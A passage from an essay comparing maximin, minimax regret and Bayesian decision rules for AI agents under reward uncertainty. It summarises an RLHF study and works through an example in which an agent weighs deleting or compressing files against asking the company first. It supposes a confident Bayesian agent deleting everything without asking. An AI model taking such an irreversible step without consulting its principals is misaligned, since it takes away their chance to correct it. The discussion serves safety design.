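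Avoiding harm in this way can greatly reduce performance. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared maximin and minimax regret for training a small language model with a learned reward model. For each prompt, their candidates are all the sets of scores whose total difference from the learned scores is within a given limit. Suppose three responses have learned scores of 3, 2 and 1, and the limit is 6. Maximin then gives each response a probability of 1/3, while minimax regret gives them 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6.

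Maximin ignores the ranking here because it guards against a large error in the score of whichever response the model gives most often. Minimax regret still uses the ranking, though it also approaches equal probabilities as the possible error grows. Wang and colleagues prove that if the learned ranking is right, minimax regret earns at least as much true reward as maximin. If the true scores are 3, 2 and 1, minimax regret averages 2.33 when the reward model ranks the responses correctly and 1.67 when it has the order backwards, while maximin averages 2 in both cases.

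In the experiments, a separate reward model scored the responses. The best improvement over the starting model was 1.43 with minimax regret, 1.27 with the standard method GRPO, and 0.79 with maximin. A simpler version of the minimax regret method reached only 1.17, so the result also depended on two refinements, which spread the correction over several responses and allowed for larger errors as the model moved away from its starting point. The scores show that maximin gave up useful improvement, but because they are averages from another learned model, they don't show which method would better avoid a rare disaster.

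Minimax regret looks much better if the agent can ask about the reward before acting. Suppose it can give up 1 unit of reward to ask the company which reward is true, and then take the best action. Asking gives 11 under reward 1 and 4 under reward 2, so the regret is 1 in both cases. An agent that minimizes maximum regret asks, and would also do so if C were not available. A Bayesian agent asks when its probability for reward 1 is between 1/7 and 4/5, but if it is 90% sure of reward 1, it deletes everything without asking. A maximin agent compresses the files without asking, because compressing guarantees 5 and asking guarantees only 4.

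If an action is irreversible and the agent can't ask about it, maximin with doing nothing as its reference point is the safer rule, provided that doing nothing is safe. If the agent can easily ask, minimax regret gives it a reason to ask without relying on a probability that could be overconfident. Both rules still need the candidate rewards to include the true reward or something close to it. Otherwise, the agent can ask questions until its largest regret across the candidates is zero and still end up with a policy that does badly by the true reward.
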